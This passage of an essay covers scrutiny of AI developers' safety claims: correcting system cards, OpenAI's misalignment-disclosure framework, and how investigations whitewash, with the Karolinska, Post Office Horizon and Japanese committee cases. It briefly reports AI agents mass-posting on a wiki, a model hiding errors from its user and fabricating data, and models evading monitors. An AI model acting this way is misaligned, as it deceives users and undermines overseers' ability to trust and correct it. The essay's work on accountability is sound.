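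Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings. The public would then learn only the purpose and dates of the work. They accept that the clause might persuade more companies to take part, but call for guarantees that developers cannot block evaluators' findings. An exit clause would be especially damaging after an accusation, because the company would have the most reason to use it if the accusation were true.

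### Dissent and data

Panel members sometimes disagree, and a report that conceals this makes its conclusions look firmer than they are. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise a body of 40 experts for this in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. The experts' report presented a broad consensus and noted only that "no member endorses every point", so readers could not tell which points were in dispute. Tucker and colleagues want such panels to publish the competing positions and the basis for each. In an investigation, dissenters should identify the finding they reject and the evidence they weigh differently. A general statement of unease is much less useful because nobody can check it.

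Investigators should also release enough data for readers to repeat the main calculation, which may be very little. In the invented example of a developer that published the lowest of ten runs, the ten results and the number of prompts per run would be enough to expose the selection and would not help an attacker. The report can also include the analysis code, each run's settings, and the grade for each answer. Dangerous prompts and transcripts can go to a government testing body such as AISI or CAISI, so that a qualified person can check them later.

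### Correcting the system card

Most readers will see the system card and never open the investigators' report, so the correction has to appear in the card. Journals faced this problem after the Schön inquiry. Bell Labs wrote to the eight journals that had published the compromised papers but left retraction to the individual co-authors, and many editors waited to hear from them. In the meantime, *Nature* posted a notice on the electronic version of each affected paper with a link to the committee's report.

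A developer publishes its own cards, so no outside editor can add a notice. Investigators can make it harder for the developer to evade a correction by writing the text themselves. For the ten-run example, it might read: "This card originally gave a harmful-answer rate of 2.5%, from one of ten runs. The rate across all ten was 5%." The notice should be dated, link to the report, and leave the old figure visible. The developer also needs to correct later cards that use the figure for comparison and reconsider any decision that relied on it. If the corrected result puts the model above a threshold in the safety framework, the developer has to say whether it will add safeguards or withdraw the model.

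Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish a response listing the recommendations they will adopt, a timetable, and their reasons for rejecting any others, and then to publish progress updates. They also want a named senior employee to be accountable for the response, and serious unresolved concerns to go to the board or another oversight body. After a dispute over safety data, the company should also accept or contest each finding. The response and each promise in it need deadlines so that outsiders can notice when the company misses one. If the company rejects the investigators' figure, it can give both numbers in its card and explain the disagreement.

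### OpenAI's disclosure policy

OpenAI has adopted a policy that could make some corrections public without an outside accusation. It did so after researchers led by the Nightingale Collective described, in early September 2026, about 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki and linked them to OpenAI's agents. OpenAI admitted that it had not publicly disclosed the episode and promised rules for future disclosures (SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026)).

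OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September, along with six reports of models behaving in unexpected or concerning ways. The company aims to disclose, among other things, "behaviour that challenges a claim in a published safety assessment", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals more AI misadventures*. This would include, for example, a case where a system card said that a model did not hide its mistakes and staff later caught it doing so. TheWrap's *OpenAI Shares 6 'Concerning' Incidents Involving Its AI Models* recounts a similar case from the six reports, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, wrote notes to itself to hide errors from its user and made up historical data.

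Any OpenAI employee can flag a case. The company aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, but it has set no fixed timetable for complex ones (Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). The Hugging Face attack would have been a complex case, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The most serious challenges to a safety claim could therefore take longest to reach the public. But OpenAI says it will report some behaviour before it has fully explained or fixed it, which is sensible because a warning can be useful long before anyone knows the cause.

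The policy covers only what models do. It applies to a model that evades its monitors, but not to an employee who leaves a failed run out of a system card. OpenAI also warns that the reports do not show how often misbehaviour occurs. They can therefore disprove a claim such as "the model never does this", but cannot be used to correct a published rate.

OpenAI's senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a flagged case needs further investigation, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. Some of them may have worked on the safety claim in question. OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators. It could also let an outsider see the full list of flagged cases, including those it decides not to publish. Otherwise, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI reports incidents selectively,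 as a developer might do with its test results.

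## How investigations whitewash, and how to detect it

A whitewash is an investigation that clears its subject without properly testing the charge. Even honest investigators can produce one if they carefully answer the wrong question or never receive the records that matter. They may also find a real problem, but then someone else overrules them, ends their work or misdescribes it.

Roger Barker, head of policy at Britain's Institute of Directors, has warned that company investigations can become "a tool for whitewashing management failures". He wants companies to avoid law firms that already work for them, according to Seladore Legal's *Dr. Roger Barker calls for corporate governance reform, highlighting independent investigations* (2024). His advice covers the investigators' ties but not what happens to their findings. In the Swedish and British cases below, each organisation had hired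 outsiders, who did find problems.

### Answering a narrower question

An inquiry can clear its subject of a related charge instead of the actual one. Merck's special committee and the Oxburgh panel, for example, mainly judged whether people had been honest rather than whether the disputed data were sound. The switch is easy to miss because the narrower finding may well be true.

One way to detect a whitewash is to write the charge next to the finding and ask whether both could be true. If a developer is accused of publishing the best of ten runs, a finding that the published score matches its log does not refute the charge, but a finding that the developer ran the test only once would.

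An inquiry that is open about its narrow scope can still become a whitewash if other people overstate what it found, for example by citing METR and Redwood Research's report on the Hugging Face attack as evidence that OpenAI's safeguards had worked.

### Karolinska overrules its investigator

In 2010 Karolinska Institutet, a Swedish medical university, and the neighbouring university hospital recruited the surgeon Paolo Macchiarini. In 2011 and 2012 he gave three patients at the hospital synthetic windpipes coated with stem cells. One patient died within months and another in January 2014. Later that year, four doctors at the hospital complained that seven of his papers described the results too favourably and misstated the patients' condition and how well the implants worked. Three of the doctors had co-authored some of the papers. Most of these dates come from the university's timeline,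 *The Macchiarini case*.

Karolinska asked Bengt Gerdin, a retired Uppsala University professor, to examine the seven papers. In May, Gerdin (2015) gave his opinion on them in *Statement of opinion on assignment ref. 2-2184/2014* and concluded that Macchiarini had committed misconduct. According to The Scientist's *Organ Engineer Cleared of Misconduct*, Gerdin found that Macchiarini had misrepresented key aspects of the work in ways that misled readers.

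Swedish rules at the time left the decision to the university's vice-chancellor, Anders Hamsten. Macchiarini and his co-authors replied to Gerdin's report in June, and on 28 August Hamsten cleared him. Karolinska Institutet (2015) announced that Macchiarini had sometimes acted "without due care", but that the flaws in the papers did not amount to misconduct.

Hamsten, who ran the university that had hired Macchiarini, based this decision on new information in Macchiarini's reply to the report. It was fair to let Macchiarini reply, and a reply can expose an investigator's mistake. But Karolinska apparently cleared him without asking Gerdin to check the new information, since Gerdin later checked it on his own initiative. In December Gerdin told Hamsten that he stood by his conclusion.

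Karolinska stood by its decision until January 2016, when *Vanity Fair* accused Macchiarini of lying on his CV and Swedish television broadcast a documentary series about his patients. The university's board then commissioned an inquiry from Sten Heckscher, a former president of Sweden's Supreme Administrative Court. Hamsten resigned nine days later. Heckscher severely criticised the university's handling of the case, from Macchiarini's recruitment to the misconduct allegations (Nordic Life Science's *KI responds to the Heckscher report on Macchiarini*). The blog For Better Science (2016) reports that he called the August 2015 clearance "poorly justified".

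The new management sent the seven papers to a national expert group. Karolinska found misconduct in one of them in December 2016 and in the other six in June 2018, just over three years after Gerdin's report. These findings showed that the 2015 clearance was wrong. In 2023 an appeal court sentenced Macchiarini to two and a half years in prison for aggravated assault on the three patients, the last of whom had died in 2017. That case concerned the operations rather than the papers.

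In 2015 Hamsten also ruled on an accusation that one of the complainants had used data from Macchiarini's group without permission, and found him careless over a grant application. Karolinska Institutet (2017) overturned this decision too.

Since 2020 a national board, rather than the researcher's own university, has decided cases of serious research misconduct in Sweden. In 2023 it found misconduct in two more of Macchiarini's papers. AI developers have no such board above them, so an investigator's contract would have to provide some of the same protection. It could require the company to send any late evidence back to the investigators, and to publish their report alongside any decision to reject it. Readers could then at least see the disagreement, as they could with Gerdin and Hamsten in 2015.

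### The Post Office ends a review early

Horizon was the computer system that British Post Office branches used for their accounts. When it showed a shortfall, the Post Office usually demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran the branch, and it prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters for theft or false accounting. Many blamed Horizon. In 2012, under pressure from campaigners and members of Parliament, the Post Office appointed the forensic accountants Second Sight to investigate.

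Second Sight published an interim report in July 2013, based on early results from four narrow "Spot Reviews", and later noted that this work was incomplete (Second Sight, 2015). One of the report's main conclusions was that investigators needed to look at a subpostmaster's whole experience of Horizon, because Horizon was much more than its software. If a confusing screen or a lost connection caused a shortfall, the Post Office could say that the software had worked correctly, and the subpostmaster would still owe the money.

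The Post Office then set up a mediation scheme, which accepted 136 cases. Second Sight reviewed the cases, and a working group under Sir Anthony Hooper, a retired appeal judge, decided which ones to recommend for mediation. Second Sight also wrote two general reports, with versions of the second in August 2014 and April 2015, according to a witness statement to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2024).

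On 10 March 2015 the Post Office closed the working group and gave Second Sight notice. Second Sight's next report was due the following day, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office ends working group for IT system investigation*. The Post Office said there was "absolutely no question of suppressing" the report, and Second Sight completed it in April. The Post Office explained that the group had little left to decide because it would now offer mediation in all the remaining cases except those in which a court had already ruled. But this excluded subpostmasters with criminal convictions, who had suffered most if Horizon was wrong.

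The Post Office's letter to Hooper that day, *Initial Complaint Review and Mediation Scheme* (2015), shows that the company had finished its own investigation of every case while Second Sight, the independent investigator, was still writing its case reviews. Second Sight was on schedule.

A draft of the Post Office's closing report on the scheme relied on the Post Office's investigations of itself. It described thorough investigations of all 136 cases and claimed that nothing in any of them suggested Horizon "has not worked as it should". The draft also mentioned Second Sight and the retired judge, so a hurried reader could easily have thought that they had reached this conclusion.

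Missing records made the dispute harder to settle. Second Sight told a parliamentary committee in early 2015 that it had not received complete prosecution files, though the Post Office said it had cooperated. Computer Weekly's *Post Office dishonesty in Horizon scandal* reports that the Post Office's head of security told staff in 2013 to shred documents that could undermine confidence in Horizon. That year, a lawyer working for the Post Office warned that its expert witnesses had not been honest in subpostmasters' trials.

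The Post Office's new chairman then commissioned another review, which Post Office (2016) contains in redacted form. The reviewers met Second Sight and Fujitsu, the company that built Horizon. But they did not try to meet Hooper, because they regarded the running and closure of his group as "second-order process matters" outside their scope. He was the one person who could have given them a judge's view of how the Post Office had treated the independent evidence.

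In 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon "contained bugs, errors and defects" and that the Post Office's contracts with subpostmasters were unfair. The 555 subpostmasters who had sued received £58 million, of which about £12 million remained after legal costs. Appeal judges began overturning convictions in large numbers in 2021, and Parliament passed a law quashing hundreds more in 2024. A public inquiry has also examined Second Sight's work and the collapse of the mediation scheme, as Computer Weekly describes.

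In March 2015, a careful reader could have noticed that the company had ended the independent review before it was complete and had then relied on its own conclusions. That was enough reason to disregard the clearance of Horizon, though the closure of the working group did not prove that Horizon was faulty.

### Japan's third-party committees

Japanese companies often respond to a scandal by appointing a "third-party committee", usually led by lawyers. The practice developed from an investigation of Yamaichi Securities, a large brokerage that collapsed in 1997, and companies soon used it in ways that damaged its reputation. In 2009, for example, three outside committees in turn examined false accounts at Futaba Industrial, a maker of car parts. The first reported in March that the false accounting was not intentional. Another had concluded by July that senior executives were liable for damages,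 and the police later arrested the former president.

The Japan Federation of Bar Associations published guidelines in 2010 to answer such criticism. Their main definition requires all members of an investigating committee to be independent of the company (as quoted in Kunihiro, 2010). The committee investigates on behalf of everyone with a stake in the company, including customers and employees, and publishes the results. An internal investigation, by contrast, serves the president or the board even if outside lawyers carry it out, and the company decides how much of the report to release (NLI Research Institute, 2025).

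This distinction became national news in January 2025, when Fuji Television faced allegations about a star presenter's treatment of a woman and about how the company had responded. Its president promised an investigation led by outside lawyers, but not a committee under the guidelines. By 20 January, 75 companies had pulled their advertisements, and an American fund with more than 7% of the parent company's shares was threatening to vote against directors (Jiji Press, *フジテレビ、対応誤り経営問題に CM差し止め、株主も圧力*). On 23 January, Fuji appointed a committee that followed the guidelines (Jiji Press, *Fuji TV Sets Up 3rd-Party Panel to Investigate Nakai Scandal*). In March, the committee concluded that the presenter had committed "sexual violence" and that executives bore heavy responsibility (The Japan Times Alpha, *Fuji TV bears heavy responsibility over Nakai's 'sexual violence'*, 2025). The presenter's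 lawyers have disputed the finding about him.

Following the guidelines is voluntary, and a company can claim to follow them without doing so. In 2014 five lawyers, two journalists and two academics formed a group to grade published reports. The accounting scholar Shinji Hatta, who has taken part in its work, described the method in a 2020 seminar (Hatta, 2020). Each member grades a report from A to D, or F if it is too poor to deserve a grade, and publishes the reasons. One report can therefore receive several different grades. The members consider ten things:

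1. Whether the investigators were independent, neutral and expert
2. Whether they had a suitable amount of time
3. Whether they had enough skilled staff
4. Whether the scope was right and wide enough
5. How accurate, deep and convincing the findings of fact are
6. How well the report explains the causes, including those in the organisation
7. Whether the recommendations would work
8. Whether the report deals properly with the responsibility of the company and its directors
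9. How useful the report is to the public
10. How closely the committee followed the bar federation's guidelines

Hatta calls the overall results "extremely pessimistic". He discusses ten investigations, criticising nine and praising one. The faults he found are more informative than the proportion he criticised, because his examples aren't a representative sample of Japanese committees. The group chooses which reports to grade, and Hatta chose the examples for a book about the failings of such committees.

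Some committees left out the most damaging subjects. Hatta says the committee investigating Toshiba, an electronics company that had overstated its profits, did not examine two serious matters. Others reached reassuring conclusions without the evidence to support them. A team working for the Japanese Olympic Committee looked into suspicious payments during Tokyo's bid for the Games. It could not contact any of the key people and did not have the bid committee's records, yet it cleared the bid of wrongdoing when it should have said it could not tell. Kobe Steel, which had falsified inspection data on its metals, never published its outside committee's report.

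Another recurring fault is that the committee relies on the organisation it is supposed to investigate. The investigators of Leopalace21, an apartment company that had put up defective buildings, accepted the company's own inquiry as correct. In another case, labour ministry officials had for years surveyed only some of Tokyo's large workplaces when they were meant to survey all of them, which distorted national wage statistics. The ministry appointed a committee, and Hatta suspects that officials wrote its report themselves. The committee concluded that staff had lied but had not covered anything up, a distinction he plainly doesn't accept. This is the Japanese case closest to a dispute over a system card, because the ministry was accused of misdescribing how it collected its own data.

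The investigation he praises was at Snow Brand Seed, which had broken the law on labelling seeds. The committee searched employees' emails and found further violations. It also showed that the company's earlier internal investigations had been careless, and recovered a script that staff had prepared for a reporter's questions. An investigator who finds something the company had not admitted has probably looked beyond what the company provided. Finding nothing new doesn't reliably show that the investigator failed to look, since there may be nothing more to find.

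The graders can judge whether a report is convincing, but without access to the company's files they cannot check whether it is right. Hatta also wants companies to disclose what they pay committee members and any later business with them, which would help readers judge the committee's independence.

### When every clearance is called a whitewash

It is also a mistake to dismiss a report just because it clears a company you are sure is guilty. Suppose that a company is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and that 20 out of every 100 inquiries are shams that would clear anyone, while the other 80 always get the answer right. If guilty and innocent companies are equally likely to get a sham, all 20 shams and 40 of the honest inquiries will clear the company. A clearance therefore raises the chance that the inquiry was a sham from 20% to 33%, which justifies some extra suspicion but not dismissal.

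But the clearance should still make the reader think the company is less likely to be guilty. Only 10 of the 60 cleared companies are guilty, so the chance of guilt falls from 50% to about 17%. Guilty companies are probably more likely to arrange a sham, but even if they arranged all 20 shams, 20 of the 70 cleared companies would be guilty, and the chance of guilt would still fall to about 29%.

When an inquiry is certain to clear its subject, the result gives readers no reason to think guilt more or less likely than they did before. Showing that a report is a whitewash therefore leaves the original charge unproven and still in need of investigation.

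If a critic would call any clearance a whitewash, even one from a good inquiry, the accusation is equally uninformative. It is fair to ask such critics what evidence would satisfy them, because a critic who can't name any isn't really objecting to the investigation. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, that evidence might be an early memo recording how OpenAI interpreted its framework.

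A critic should name the criterion for judging an inquiry before the findings come out, because every inquiry has some weakness that a disappointed reader can find later. Suppose there are ten reasonable criteria and a sound inquiry has a 10% chance of failing each one. If the failures are independent, the inquiry has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of failing at least one. A critic who picks the criterion afterwards can therefore condemn most sound inquiries, much as a developer can pick the best of ten test runs.

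Objections to an investigation deserve more weight when they are made before anyone knows the findings. Fuji's sponsors and shareholders objected to its first plan at that stage, while the company could still fix the problem. The Commons committee also warned about gaps between the Climatic Research Unit inquiries before the Oxburgh panel had reported.

The campaign for subpostmasters is harder to judge. In its letter to Hooper, the Post Office complained that the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance had registered a standing vote for mediation in every case and no longer took a full part in the working group's discussions. A vote that never varies cannot help distinguish strong cases from weak ones. But mediation is only a chance to be heard, so it was reasonable to want it for everyone. The campaigners were also right about Horizon. Their distrust was a good reason to examine the Post Office's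 evidence more closely, though it could not replace that evidence.

The wording of a clearance is a poor guide to its quality. In February 2018 Karolinska decided that a different stem cell study did not constitute misconduct, but criticised its methods and documentation (Karolinska Institutet's *Researcher cleared of misconduct but does not escape criticism* (2018)). Hamsten's 2015 decision was worded almost the same way. It was suspect because an outside expert had found misconduct in the same papers and had not had a chance to test the new evidence. Calling the 2018 decision a whitewash would require evidence of a comparable fault.

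### A reader's checklist

Readers can answer several of these questions before an investigation ends, and should write down their answers then. A bad answer is a reason to give less weight to a finding that clears the developer.

| Question | When to ask it | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Could the charge be true even if every finding is correct? | When the terms appear, and again at the end | Merck's managers might not have knowingly endangered patients, but its research could still have misled doctors |
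| Can anyone with a stake in the result overrule the investigators? | Before | Karolinska's vice-chancellor rejected Gerdin's finding |
| Can the company end the work early? | Before | The Post Office closed the working group while Second Sight was still writing |
| Has the company promised to publish the full report? | Before | Kobe Steel published no committee report, and OpenAI released only a summary of WilmerHale's review |
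| Did the investigators test the company's final reply? | After | Gerdin examined Macchiarini's new evidence only after the university had relied on it |
| Does the conclusion allow for missing records and witnesses? | After | The Japanese Olympic Committee's team reached no key witness but still cleared the bid |
| Did the investigators check the company's own account? | After | Leopalace21's investigators accepted its internal inquiry |
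| Who wrote the summary, and whose findings are in it? | After | The Post Office summarised its own case investigations |
| Did the investigators find anything that the company had not admitted? | After | Snow Brand Seed's committee found further violations, a good sign |
| Would a sound inquiry into an innocent company pass my test? | Before | Karolinska's 2018 clearance resembles the one from 2015, but that alone doesn't make it wrong |
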